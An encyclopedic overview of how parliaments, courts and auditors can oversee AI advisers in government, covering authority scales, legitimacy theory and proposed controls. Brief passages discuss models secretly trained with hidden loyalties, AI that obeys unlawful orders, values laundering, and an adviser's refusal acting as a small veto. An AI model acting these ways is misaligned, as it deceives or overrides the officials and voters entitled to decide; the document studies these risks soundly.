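# Democratic oversight of AI advisers in government and international rules on what AI may decide

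## What it means for an AI system to advise a government

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to search files, summarise replies to public consultations, draft legal text and recommend decisions, and a few have given an AI system a formal position. An *AI adviser* is an AI system whose output informs a public decision that a human office-holder formally takes. The office-holder may be a minister choosing between policies, a member of parliament preparing to vote, or a caseworker deciding one person's claim. Much of the debate about AI advisers concerns how voters, parliaments and courts can keep control of them. The debate also covers common rules that states could agree on about what an AI may decide.

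The debate depends on the difference between legal power and influence. *Decision-making authority* is the legal power to settle a matter in a way that binds others. An adviser lacks this power by definition, but it can still have *de facto authority* if its influence is so strong that its output settles the matter. For example, if a minister signs whatever an AI system ranks first, the system in effect makes the decision, even though the minister holds the legal power.

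### A scale of authority

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without human help. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a later example. Five levels are enough for AI systems that advise governments.

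| Step | What the system does | What happens if the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve | Finds documents that bear on a question | No decision |
| 2. Summarise | Condenses them into a briefing | No decision |
| 3. Recommend | Ranks the options or proposes one | No decision |
| 4. Decide unless a human objects | Issues a decision that takes effect after a set time | The decision takes effect |
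| 5. Decide alone | Issues a decision with immediate effect | The decision is already in force |

The right-hand column shows that a system is no longer advisory from step 4 on, where an official's inaction puts the system's choice into effect instead of leaving things as they were. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI used to run computer systems, applies much the same test, setting a system's level by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A tool that starts choosing its own diagnostic queries becomes more capable but gains no authority if it can still only read data. Model size and fluent prose don't affect the level either. A government can therefore buy a far stronger model and stay on the same step, while a crude program that rejects every late application is at the top of the scale.

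The lower limit of what counts as advice is less clear. A search tool that fetches a statute by its number is hardly advising anyone. But a tool that picks which ten of four thousand consultation replies an official reads first is advising, because its selection shapes the decision.

The ARC framework borrows a set of levels from Feng and colleagues that are named for the role of the human user: operator, collaborator, consultant, and approver. These labels can be misleading in a discussion of advisory AI. At the "consultant" level, the human advises the AI agent, which leads the work and asks the person for expertise and preferences.

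One piece of software can also occupy several steps. In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied automated decisions in four areas of Danish administration. In illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, the systems made 70 to 80 per cent of decisions with no official involved and passed the harder cases to an official with suggested next steps. In the fourth area, return to work after long illness, officials handled every case. In the first three areas, then, whether a system is advisory depends on the particular decision.

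The scale cannot measure de facto authority. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes a "score-to-action layer", the thresholds and exception rules through which an agency turns a model's output into administrative action. Suppose a model only scores benefit claims for risk of error, and an agency rule suspends payment on every claim that scores above 80. The model is formally an adviser, but its score determines whether payment is suspended, and whoever set the threshold at 80 made the real decision.

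Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that which step suits a decision depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm may handle most of a decision that needs little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In the mixed cases, Green would have a human decide by default and use the algorithm only if tests show that it improves the result. Choosing between policies takes discretion because it means weighing conflicting goals, so by this reasoning even an excellent model should at most advise, and only if it passes such tests. Green was writing about algorithms that apply predetermined rules. Language models fit that description less well because they respond to the particulars of a case, but his point about conflicting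 goals does not depend on it.

### What a large language model is

Most recent proposals for AI advisers involve large language models, which are programs that continue text. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Further training steers the model towards following instructions and giving the kind of answer the developer prefers. In use, the model receives a prompt, which contains the question and any accompanying instructions and documents. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the prompt, so asking "which reform is fairest?" instead of "which reform is the best value?" can lead the model to choose a different reform from the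 same documents. Answers can also differ between versions of a model, because their parameters differ, and between suppliers, because they train on different texts and reward different answers. Even an identical prompt can produce two different replies, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five classes. In *hand-coded* systems, people write the rules. *Glass-box* systems learn rules from data, and experts can inspect those rules. *Black-box* systems also learn from data, but experts can't inspect the rules they learn. *General-purpose* systems, such as language models, are black boxes that a developer trains for broad use and others adapt. *Agentic* systems can also pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings. With a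 general-purpose system, an outside company usually controls the training and the data, and the public body can neither fully inspect nor fully control the system. The model can explain its answers fluently, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached them.

The classes also matter for reading research, because a finding about a risk score does not automatically hold for a chatbot that writes policy briefings. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that many left the system unspecified or drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of language models as advisers to Romanian legislators, is more careful about this. It compares models by supplier, design and size, from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters.

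### The chain of democratic control

Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, describes parliamentary democracy as a system in which one person or group delegates a task to another and then holds them to account. A later book with the same title, by Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), examines four stages of delegation in 17 West European countries. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants.

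Accountability runs back up the chain. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answering to a parliamentary committee is the standard example. Other forums operate alongside the chain. Courts can strike down unlawful decisions, audit offices examine how departments spend money and run their programmes, and ombudsmen investigate citizens' complaints. These arrangements are imperfect even without AI. Strøm lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the weaknesses of parliamentary government.

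An AI adviser is most often used at the last link, where civil servants prepare material for a minister. It can also be used higher up, when a member of parliament consults a commercial chatbot or a minister does so privately, bypassing the civil service. In each case, a supplier that no voter or parliament appointed gains influence.

An AI adviser cannot be a link in the chain of accountability, at least on Bovens's definition, because a language model can produce a justification on request but has no post to lose. Someone else has to answer for its advice, and Rystrøm and colleagues name as candidates the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system, and the vendor that built it. Norms of good administration partly settle who is responsible. Roehl and Crompvoets point out that a public body cannot pass its responsibility for a decision to its software supplier,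 or escape it by pleading that "the computer says no".

Governments already rely on experts whom nobody elected. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, observes that democracies generally reserve policy choices for elected office-holders, yet let independent central banks and regulators make some of them. This is tolerable because legislation sets the purposes these bodies must pursue and the means they may use, and parliament can reverse their choices or end their independence. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes administrative law as a model for AI because it already governs agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts above them and may drift from their original goals. The analogy is useful for deciding what to delegate and on what terms, but less so for checking decisions afterwards.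 A committee can summon the head of an agency and press for reasons, whereas Caputo warns that people may be unable to understand an AI's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests.

### Human oversight and democratic oversight

*Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, check, override or stop an AI system in use. In the narrow form most relevant to advice, one person checks one output, as in Green's example of a judge who decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. *Democratic oversight* is control over the public sector's use of AI by voters and by the bodies that answer to them or act for them, such as parliaments, courts and audit offices. For example, a parliament can consider whether courts should use the algorithm at all.

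Legislators have relied heavily on the narrow kind. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms and concluded that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can do the checking. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. He also found confusion about what the checking is for. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use risk scores provided that the scores did not change their decisions. Green notes that such advice has no purpose, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

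Reviewing an AI system's individual outputs and overseeing the decision to adopt it are both necessary, and neither can replace the other. Even a reviewer who catches every error in the outputs does not oversee the decision to adopt the system. Green argues that good reviewers make that decision harder to challenge, because the agency can point to them. He would require agencies to justify a system in writing, with evidence that the proposed human checks work, and bar them from using it until the public has reviewed and approved the justification. Someone would still have to check each briefing, because a legislature that approved the system months earlier will not catch a false figure in it.

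### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Almost every reform leaves some people worse off, and a liberal state relies on most of them to comply anyway. For Scharpf, legitimacy grounds their obligation to comply, and a policy needs stronger justification the more it cuts into interests people care about. Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from people having a say through elections and participation (government *by* the people). *Output legitimacy* comes from policies that solve people's problems (government *for* the people). Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from how officials make decisions between input and output. Schmidt judges it by efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation.

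Both authors were writing about the European Union, where the worry was that capable institutions were removed from elections. AI advice raises a similar worry. The usual case for it is an output argument, that it improves forecasts and policy. Scharpf answers such arguments by saying that strong performance on one dimension cannot fully make up for a deficit on another. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) reaches the same view of public agencies, which must be accurate but also owe people reasons, participation and review.

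Schmidt concedes that the boundaries between input, throughput and output are fuzzy, since a civil-society group's contribution can count as any of the three depending on where it enters the process. For example, when an AI summarises a consultation, the replies are input and the summarising is throughput, and a bad summary damages both.

### An invented example: ranking three benefit reforms

Suppose a minister for social affairs can afford one of three reforms. Reform A raises the basic benefit, Reform B lets claimants keep more of it when they start to earn, and Reform C restricts it to the poorest households. An AI adviser forecasts the effects of each reform, scores it from 0 to 10 on reducing poverty, holding down cost and encouraging work, and ranks the three by weighted average. All figures in this example are invented.

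| Reform | Poverty | Cost | Work | Equal weights | 60% on poverty, 20% on each other | 60% on cost, 20% on each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | **6.8** | 4.4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8 | **6.3** | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.2 | **7.2** |

**Who chose the criteria?** The three rankings use identical forecasts, but each puts a different reform first because the weights differ, so whoever sets the weights makes the political choice. If the minister set them, or parliament did so by law, the ranking follows from a decision by people whom voters can remove. If an official typed only "rank these reforms by overall benefit", no one wrote down any weights, and the order reflects the wording of the prompt and the supplier's training. Asking the model afterwards what weights it used will produce a plausible answer, but not a record of how it made the ranking. Someone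 also chose which reforms to compare, and the tables don't show any that were dropped at the summarising stage.

If the AI system's ranking stays in the minister's office, it can sway the decision without the opposition, the press or claimants being able to challenge it. Publishing the ranking alone would help little, since critics also need the criteria and the prompt. Ministers have a good reason to resist publication, because many governments keep civil servants' advice confidential so that it stays frank. One compromise would be to give a parliamentary committee or the audit office confidential access.

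**Who may refuse it?** The minister may legally refuse the ranking, but this can be harder in practice if the briefing arrives the night before the budget, or if the finance ministry demands written reasons only from ministers who reject the top-ranked reform. The system is still on step 3 in these cases. If a regulation brought the top-ranked reform into force after thirty days unless the minister objected, the system would be on step 4 and would no longer be an adviser. Parliament can also refuse a reform that needs a statute. Claimants cannot refuse the ranking, though they may be able to challenge the decisions that follow from it.

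**Who answers for the result?** Suppose the minister picks C, which the model ranked first, and poverty rises. When parliament questions the minister, citing the model's ranking explains the choice but doesn't justify it. The supplier has a contract with the department and owes parliament no explanation. If the audit office wants to check whether the advice was sound, it needs the exact prompt, the documents, the model version and the output. If the department kept none of these and the supplier has since withdrawn that version, a new run may well rank A first, and nobody will be able to establish what the minister was told.

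## Proposed designs for AI advisers under democratic control

The minister choosing between three benefit reforms had an AI ranking of them, but no rules on who could write the prompt, who could see the answer or which records the department had to keep. Several scholars and policy groups have drafted such rules. Nearly all of their proposals leave the final decision with a human, but they differ on who should have access to the AI and on how much protection a human decision offers when the people making it depend on software for their facts. Few of the proposals have been put into practice, so there is little evidence of whether they work.

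### An adviser for every member of an assembly

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could replace the human experts who advise a democratic assembly. He imagines several hundred elected representatives drawing up a regulation. They first consult experts, then deliberate, and finally take a majority vote. The models take part only in the consultation, where each representative can question them alone and as often as needed, and the models may explain, summarise and recommend.

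Špecián's main argument is that AI models would make expertise easier to access. Human experts are scarce and hard to book, and they usually give one report or hearing to the whole assembly. A model is always available, can avoid jargon, and will combine law with economics in one answer, which specialists are reluctant to do. It also has no career or client to protect, though Špecián doesn't think this makes it neutral. He was writing about models of the GPT-4 generation and assumed they could pass on expertise but not do research of their own. Newer models can do research, which makes them more useful to consult, but a layperson will also find their answers harder to check.

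Špecián worries less about invented facts than about what he calls value imposition. Any adviser has to decide what to put first and what to leave out, so a developer's values can influence the assembly even through a briefing with no factual errors. His main defence is the assembly's ordinary procedure. Members have to give reasons in debate, which exposes false claims and hidden assumptions. Voting then cancels out many of the remaining errors, if different members make different mistakes.

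A lot depends on that proviso. Suppose 101 members vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. The majority will be correct about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 follow one adviser that is correct 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be too. Špecián expects AI advice to make members more independent, because each can explore the question from their own starting point. That is plausible for the questions they ask, but if they all ask the same model, any slant in its answers will reach all of them.

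Špecián therefore adds safeguards. The assembly could require custom training, for instance on legislative records and writings about deliberative democracy, and a democratic process, rather than the developer, would set the model's ground rules. Short courses and public manuals would teach members to write better queries and judge the answers. Members could also put each question to several independently trained models, since he expects their answers to conflict when they invent facts. Agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy if the models had learned from much the same text.

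None of this would detect advice that is accurate but selective, so he would also have models debate each other and write dissenting opinions. The idea of dissents comes from Pamuk, who proposed them for human expert committees as a way to show lay decision-makers the uncertainty and value trade-offs behind a recommendation. Debates and dissents give busy people more to read. Špecián suggests an interface that sends each query to several models and summarises the majority and dissenting views, but he concedes that setting it up raises value questions of its own.

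The manuals would be public, but Špecián does not ask members to publish their queries. Publishing the queries would let voters see what influenced a vote, but it would also discourage members from asking anything that revealed ignorance or doubts about their party's position.

### Three futures for parliaments, and a legal line

In Policy Circle's *Can artificial intelligence strengthen democracy?*, Gambacciani and Viganò attribute three possible trajectories for legislatures to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. In an *augmented assembly*, AI assists and human judgement comes first. In a *data-driven legislature*, AI becomes central to decisions and political debate gives way to evidence-based processing. In a *shadowed legislature*, the executive holds most of the AI capability and parliament falls behind. Gambacciani and Viganò place Italy closest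 to the augmented assembly because its parliament's internal guidelines require officials or politicians to review AI output.

These three scenarios are among five for 2040 in *Parliamentary AI Futures*. The other two describe a widening gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and technology companies that take over public functions. The introduction describes all five as AI-generated examples for discussion, so they are neither forecasts nor IPU policy. Parliamentarians debated them in November 2025 at *The future of parliaments*, a session of a conference that the IPU co-organised in Kuala Lumpur. One question was which limits on AI are essential to democratic legitimacy. The IPU's own answer, in *From vision to action* (2026), is that AI "must augment human judgement, never replace it".

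*Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process* (Bresciani and Palmirani, 2024) offers a legal test for where an augmented assembly turns into a data-driven one, which the scenarios don't show. It sorts AI by its function in law-making. *Assistive AI* supports the people who take the decision. *Decision-making AI* is AI that a legal rule authorises to make a binding decision without human intervention. *Enhancing AI* provides a form of assistance that no human could, such as finding patterns in enormous data sets.

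They argue that assistive AI is constitutionally acceptable with safeguards, because parliaments already depend on unelected people to draft, translate and explain. Members often can't follow an expert's reasoning either, yet no constitutional democracy has banned experts from parliament, and some constitutional courts require legislators to take scientific knowledge into account. By this argument, anyone who rejects AI advice only because it is opaque should also reject much expert advice.

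Bresciani and Palmirani object to AI that makes decisions for a parliament, because most constitutions stop a parliament from handing its legislative function to someone else, and the AI's developer might acquire that function. They extend the objection to procedural decisions, such as whether an amendment is admissible, because members must be free to dispute these and voters must know whom to blame. They are more open to laws that adjust themselves, such as a speed limit that software changes with the weather. Even then, parliament must specify the criteria, people must be able to validate the data analysis, and drivers must be able to find out the current limit.

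The comparison with human experts does not hold for enhancing AI. Other experts can publicly dispute a human expert's opinion, but if no human can check an AI's result, parliament can only accept or reject it. Bresciani and Palmirani liken such a result to religious truth. They call for special caution in the body of the article, but in the abstract they go further and group enhancing AI with uses that tend to be incompatible with constitutional principles. This leaves it unclear how strongly they object to enhancing AI, which matters more as models improve. A model could read a million consultation replies overnight, which no team of clerks could do, although clerks could still check a sample.

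The test is weak because it looks at legal rules and ignores actual influence. Bresciani and Palmirani consider the objection that people accept what machines tell them, so that assistance becomes decision. They reply that spotting typing errors is obviously only assistance, that education can correct the bias, and that a member who always follows the AI is making a political choice as long as the law allows a different one. These replies preserve the legal distinction between assistance and decision but don't address the AI's authority in practice. The research Green collected on how poorly people check algorithms also casts doubt on the hope that education can correct the bias.

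Their more practical safeguards include parliamentary control over how its AI tools are built and changed, and enough human staff to carry on if a system fails. Opposition parties need fair access, and if computing power is scarce, parliament could ration it by party size, much as it does debating time. Every member must be able to use the tools, whatever their digital skills or disabilities. Parliament would have to put these safeguards in its own rules of procedure or in the constitution, because ordinary laws may not govern its internal work.

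### Parliament's own adviser

De Vrieze, who works at the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, states the worry described in the shadowed legislature more directly. He warns in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* that AI lets governments analyse and act on information faster than parliaments and courts can examine what they do. He expects poorer countries' parliaments to suffer most, because they may lack the money and expertise to catch up.

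The imbalance is already visible. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while congressional committees have small staffs and depend on records that the agencies produce. In a poll at the Kuala Lumpur conference, no participant described their parliament's use of AI as advanced. The IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* reports that 23 parliaments met in Rome and found that they were struggling to keep their governance, skills and culture in step with the technology.

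AI could also weaken the checks inside the executive. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation, points out that officials and soldiers sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders, as South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis. An AI system that replaced them might comply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* raises another risk, that someone could secretly train a model to advance a particular actor's interests. In the United States, only executive agencies can check government models for this, and the executive also has leverage over the companies that build them.

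De Vrieze replies that parliaments should adopt AI themselves and train their members and staff to use it. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) add that AI in a democracy should spread power, so it matters who controls the tool. They argue that a legislative office gives up its own power if it uses AI to turn the wishes of party leaders or an interest group into legal text. But if the legislator has exclusive control of a trustworthy tool, it can turn the legislator's principles into a bill without a lobbyist's help and help the office consider the views of many more constituents.

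Schneier and Sanders give control to individual legislators, whereas Bresciani and Palmirani give it to parliament as a whole. A shared tool gives small parties the same quality of advice as large ones, but whoever configures it can influence every member. Letting members choose their own tools avoids this problem but favours the offices with the most money. A parliament could combine the two approaches by paying for several models and letting each member choose among them.

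An independent adviser still wouldn't give parliament access to the government's files, and Caputo notes that AI cannot make legislators oversee the executive if they don't want to. If the ministry and parliament rent the same company's model, they may also get advice with the same slant. And a legislature that can't work without a company's product has a reason to regulate that company leniently.

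### Making agencies easier to check

Caputo wants those who oversee government agencies to use AI to do so. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need expertise to handle complex problems, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand expert decisions. Overseers therefore check whether an agency followed the right procedure, and the number of procedures grows. For example, the latest revision of the US standard for fine particle pollution took three years to change one number. It drew 700,000 comments, and the agency wrote a 200-page preamble.

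Caputo calls a government *scrutable* if outsiders can understand it well enough to question it. He proposes a tool that would let congressional staff query the full record of any major rule. They could ask which assumptions produce the agency's cost estimate and check whether the benefits still exceed the costs under a different discount rate (the rate at which the analysis marks down future effects). The public would get a chatbot whose explanations cite the same record and have no legal force. On questions of value, the AI should set out the trade-offs and leave the choice to people. Otherwise it risks "values laundering", or passing off a political choice as a technical result.

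The agency would run the public chatbot, so it could slant the explanations towards its own proposal. Caputo would require it by law to present credible alternatives with their strongest supporting arguments, and would let people sue if it did not.

Agencies would use AI too, and Caputo adds three legal devices to control that use. The first is a *Model and System Dossier* for each system an agency relies on. It would record the system's role in decisions, its data, test results, later changes, the responsible officials and any secrecy terms in the supplier's contract. It would also cover whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice. The second, a *material-model-change trigger*, would require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a new version substantially alters the outcomes, the reasoning or the effects on particular groups.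 The third, *deference to audit*, would have courts presume the technical parts of a decision reasonable if the system had passed a defined audit with independent verification, though a challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw.

With a dossier, the auditors of the benefit ranking would know which model version the department had used. They might still lack the exact prompt and answer, because a dossier describes a system and not every exchange with it. Forethought would close that gap by requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and giving them the legal status of federal records. It notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so if the department keeps no log, there may be no record of the exchange.

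Caputo accepts that his reform, which is meant to reduce paperwork, starts by adding some. He says it works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, for example because one audit covers thousands of decisions. If audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, he writes, the dossier is just another layer of paperwork and the proposal fails.

### Who writes the adviser's rules

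Špecián wants a democratic process to set an adviser's ground rules but doesn't specify one. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to grade the options. Their Democracy Levels concern public control over AI and not advice from AI, and they measure how much power an authority has transferred to a democratic process such as a citizens' assembly. Take rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people:

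| Level | Who decides the rules |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone |
| L1 | The authority, after hearing the assembly's recommendations |
| L2 | The assembly, unless the authority amends or vetoes its rules by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The assembly, with binding effect |
| L4 | As L3, and a set event, such as the release of a new model, starts the process automatically |
| L5 | As L4, and democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

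The company Anthropic tried something close to L1 when it had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for its AI. It trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say a higher level isn't always better, because badly informed or unrepresentative participants can make harmful binding decisions. So they separately assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust. Binding power can also have a time limit, such as two years.

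The framework fits a company better than a parliament. A company's managers have no public mandate to decide how an AI may persuade voters, so almost any transfer of power adds some democratic control. A parliament does have a mandate, and a citizens' assembly that could bind it would need its own justification. L1 or L2 therefore suits a parliamentary adviser better.

Another approach builds a limit into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that are loyal to the people they serve but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be more prone to abuse. The proposal is modelled on the law for human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment, explains that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves,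 which stops their principals from profiting by having someone else break it. AI agents that refuse to break the law could provide part of the check that Forethought fears will be lost when software replaces officials.

The proposal works better for AI agents that take actions than for advisers that only write. An agent that freezes an opposition leader's bank account without legal authority breaks the law, but an adviser that writes a memo on how to do it may not. An adviser that refuses also gains a small veto, because its reading of the law prevails until someone overrides it. Where the law is in real dispute, an adviser that gives a reasoned warning and then does the work would leave more of the decision with the minister and the courts.

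Forethought supports the idea but lists open questions, including which laws an AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some laws are poorly suited to AI. Many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and some actions that are harmless when people take them could do damage when AI takes them at machine speed and scale.

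Forethought's other proposals rely on legislation. Its main concern is military, intelligence, surveillance and police use, where secrecy weakens the ordinary checks. In the United States, only a defence department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time, whereas repealing a statute takes another vote. Forethought also suggests expiry clauses and mandatory external audits for any future government-led AI project. It acknowledges that some of its rules could slow adoption, and prefers those that add protection without reducing capability much.

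### Eight controls and what they cost

Between them, these designs contain eight main controls. Some authors propose only a version of the control listed.

| Control | Proposed by | Failure it should prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote for the AI | Špecián; Bresciani and Palmirani | Software settles a public matter and voters have nobody to remove | Slower decisions, and no protection if members simply follow the advice |
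| Published prompts and outputs | Forethought, as official logs | A leading prompt or slanted answer sways a decision unseen | Less frank questions, risk to confidential material, a motive to use private accounts |
| Several competing models | Špecián | One supplier's errors or values reach everyone | Higher fees and more reading, with no protection against errors the models share |
| Written human reason for following or rejecting advice | Caputo, for the highest stakes | Officials approve advice without thinking about it | Staff time, and the AI can write the reason |
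| Legislative authorisation | Forethought | The executive adopts a system, or drops its limits, on its own | Delay, and little scrutiny where the government controls parliament |
| Expiry date | Ovadya and colleagues; Forethought | An arrangement outlives the conditions that justified it | Repeated reviews, which become a formality once staff depend on the system |
| Independent audit | Caputo; Forethought | Bias, faults or hidden loyalties go unnoticed | Scarce experts, disputes over trade secrets, false comfort from a weak audit |
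| Public ownership | Caputo, for core functions | A supplier gains leverage over the state | Large investment, perhaps a weaker model, and more power for whoever runs it |

Denying the AI a vote is the easiest of these designs to adopt, but it does the least to limit the AI's influence. Requiring written reasons is more demanding, but officials should have to give them whether they follow the advice or reject it. Caputo would also track how often each official overrides the system and treat an official who never does so as a warning sign. An official may rarely override a system because its advice is usually good, so auditors could check by planting known errors in the advice and counting how many the official catches.

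Some of the controls also conflict with or depend on each other. Full publication would damage the private exploration that Špecián values, although confidential logs open to an auditor would preserve much of it. An expiry date is of little use without an audit, because parliament would have no evidence for deciding whether to renew. Public ownership could end a parliament's dependence on a commercial supplier, but if a ministry runs the model, the parliament relies on the body it is supposed to check. A parliament that wants independence from both has to pay for its own system, or at least for staff who can test someone else's.

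## Arguments about whether AI advice can be legitimate

Almost every design for an AI adviser leaves the final decision to a human. A short argument explains why this should protect democracy:

1. The authority to make public decisions belongs to elected officials and the people they appoint.
2. Advice leaves this authority with them, because they are free to reject it.
3. A practice that leaves authority with the people it belongs to takes nothing from democracy.
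4. So AI advice takes nothing from democracy.

Premise 3 is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. All three premises have critics, some of whom want less AI in government and some of whom want much more.

### Does knowing better entitle anyone to rule?

If an AI knew better than ministers which policies work, why should the ministers keep their authority? Philosophers have long debated the human version of this question. David Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*, and Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the case for it that Estlund wants to resist. This argument starts from two claims: some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and in any society some people are better than the rest at recognising those outcomes. It concludes that procedures are more likely to be legitimate if these people hold most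 or all of the power.

Estlund grants that some people know more but denies that this entitles them to rule. A state coerces people, so it has to justify its procedures with reasons they can understand and could accept. "These people know best" is not such a reason, because citizens can reasonably disagree about who knows best and distrust whoever is named as the expert. Similarly, a doctor can be right that a patient needs an operation but still needs the patient's consent to perform it.

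Estlund's point does not count against an adviser whose advice the government can easily refuse. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund considers a state legitimate if it may issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them, and considers it to have authority if its commands can create duties. An adviser does not issue or enforce commands, or create duties. Estlund's distinction even helps defenders of AI advice, since it gives them a principled reason to seek the best available knowledge while leaving power with someone other than the adviser.

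Danaher follows another philosopher, Lippert-Rasmussen, in defining epistocracy more widely, as any arrangement that favours some decision-makers because of their supposed knowledge, even if only for a few decisions. Danaher extends the worry to algorithms that governments favour for the same reason. Taken literally, this definition would make an epistocrat of every finance ministry economist whose forecasts the minister trusts, but it does cover a real problem. The finance ministry that asks for written reasons only when a minister rejects the top-ranked reform gives the ranking a privileged position that nobody voted for. The only justification for that rule is the ranking's supposed accuracy, so Estlund's objection applies to it.

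Sætra (2020), in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence*, challenges premise 1 more directly. He imagines an AI that is better than people at forming policy and considers five objections to letting it govern, based on the place of politics in human life, participation, the inability of machines to be moral, transparency and accountability. He concludes that none of them defeats the idea if people set society's direction and fundamental goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also thinks such a system could in theory improve participation.

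The defence is limited because it assumes an AI with these abilities and leaves the goals to humans. Its weak point is the distinction between goals and means. Most parties would endorse the goal "Reduce poverty at a reasonable cost", but it does not determine which of the three benefit reforms in the invented example to choose, since each came first under some set of weights. Rymon, in a review of AI and political representation, sees representatives moving towards the role Sætra gives them, in which they design the systems that take decisions instead of taking the decisions themselves. One of Rymon's six conditions for this to strengthen representation is explicit democratic authorisation of the objectives. Those objectives would have to be as precise as the weights in a ranking, but politicians often reach agreement by leaving such weights vague.

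### Values laundering

Premise 2 assumes that an official who is free to reject advice knows what the choice is. Caputo warns about values laundering, in which political choices are disguised as technical results. This can leave an official with the legal power to choose but unaware that there is a choice. Caputo distinguishes three kinds of administrative decision. Some apply fairly fixed criteria to large numbers of cases, such as disability claims. Others set technical rules, such as air-quality standards. The rest are trade-offs, such as privacy against security, on which reasonable people disagree even when they agree about the science. He thinks these trade-offs carry the most serious risk because they need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply.

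Technical work also often involves choices about values. In an invented example, a flood barrier costs £100 million today and will prevent £400 million of damage in fifty years. An analyst converts the future benefit to today's value by dividing it by (1 + *r*)<sup>50</sup>, where *r* is the discount rate. The benefit is worth about £149 million today at a rate of 2 per cent a year, but only about £56 million at 4 per cent. It exceeds the cost only if the rate is below about 2.8 per cent. Part of the disagreement over the right rate is about how much today's taxpayers owe to people fifty years from now. If a minister reads only "not recommended: costs exceed benefits", the AI system or whoever configured it has settled that question.

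Human experts do this too, and Caputo notes that scholars have described scientific advice to governments in similar terms. One difference is that AI can spread a single set of values further. An economist's assumptions affect one department, and a colleague in the next office may dispute them. Špecián worried about a developer's values reaching one assembly. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the same influence across a whole population, where a few developers could shift collective choices in the same direction.

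AI can also expose laundering. Caputo's tool for congressional staff would do this by rerunning an agency's figures at a different discount rate. But officials have to ask for such checks, or the adviser's standing instructions have to require them. Premise 2 is therefore more likely to hold for an adviser that must list its value assumptions and show which of them would change the recommendation. Some assumptions will remain hidden, because a model can't list a preference that affects its wording if nobody has identified it.

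### Danaher's argument from algocracy

*Algocracy* is rule in which algorithms structure or settle public decisions in ways citizens cannot follow or contest. Danaher himself uses the word neutrally for any system of governance organised around algorithms. What he calls the threat of algocracy is the loss of participation and understanding. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
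- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for participation and understanding.
- Growing reliance on such systems therefore threatens legitimacy.

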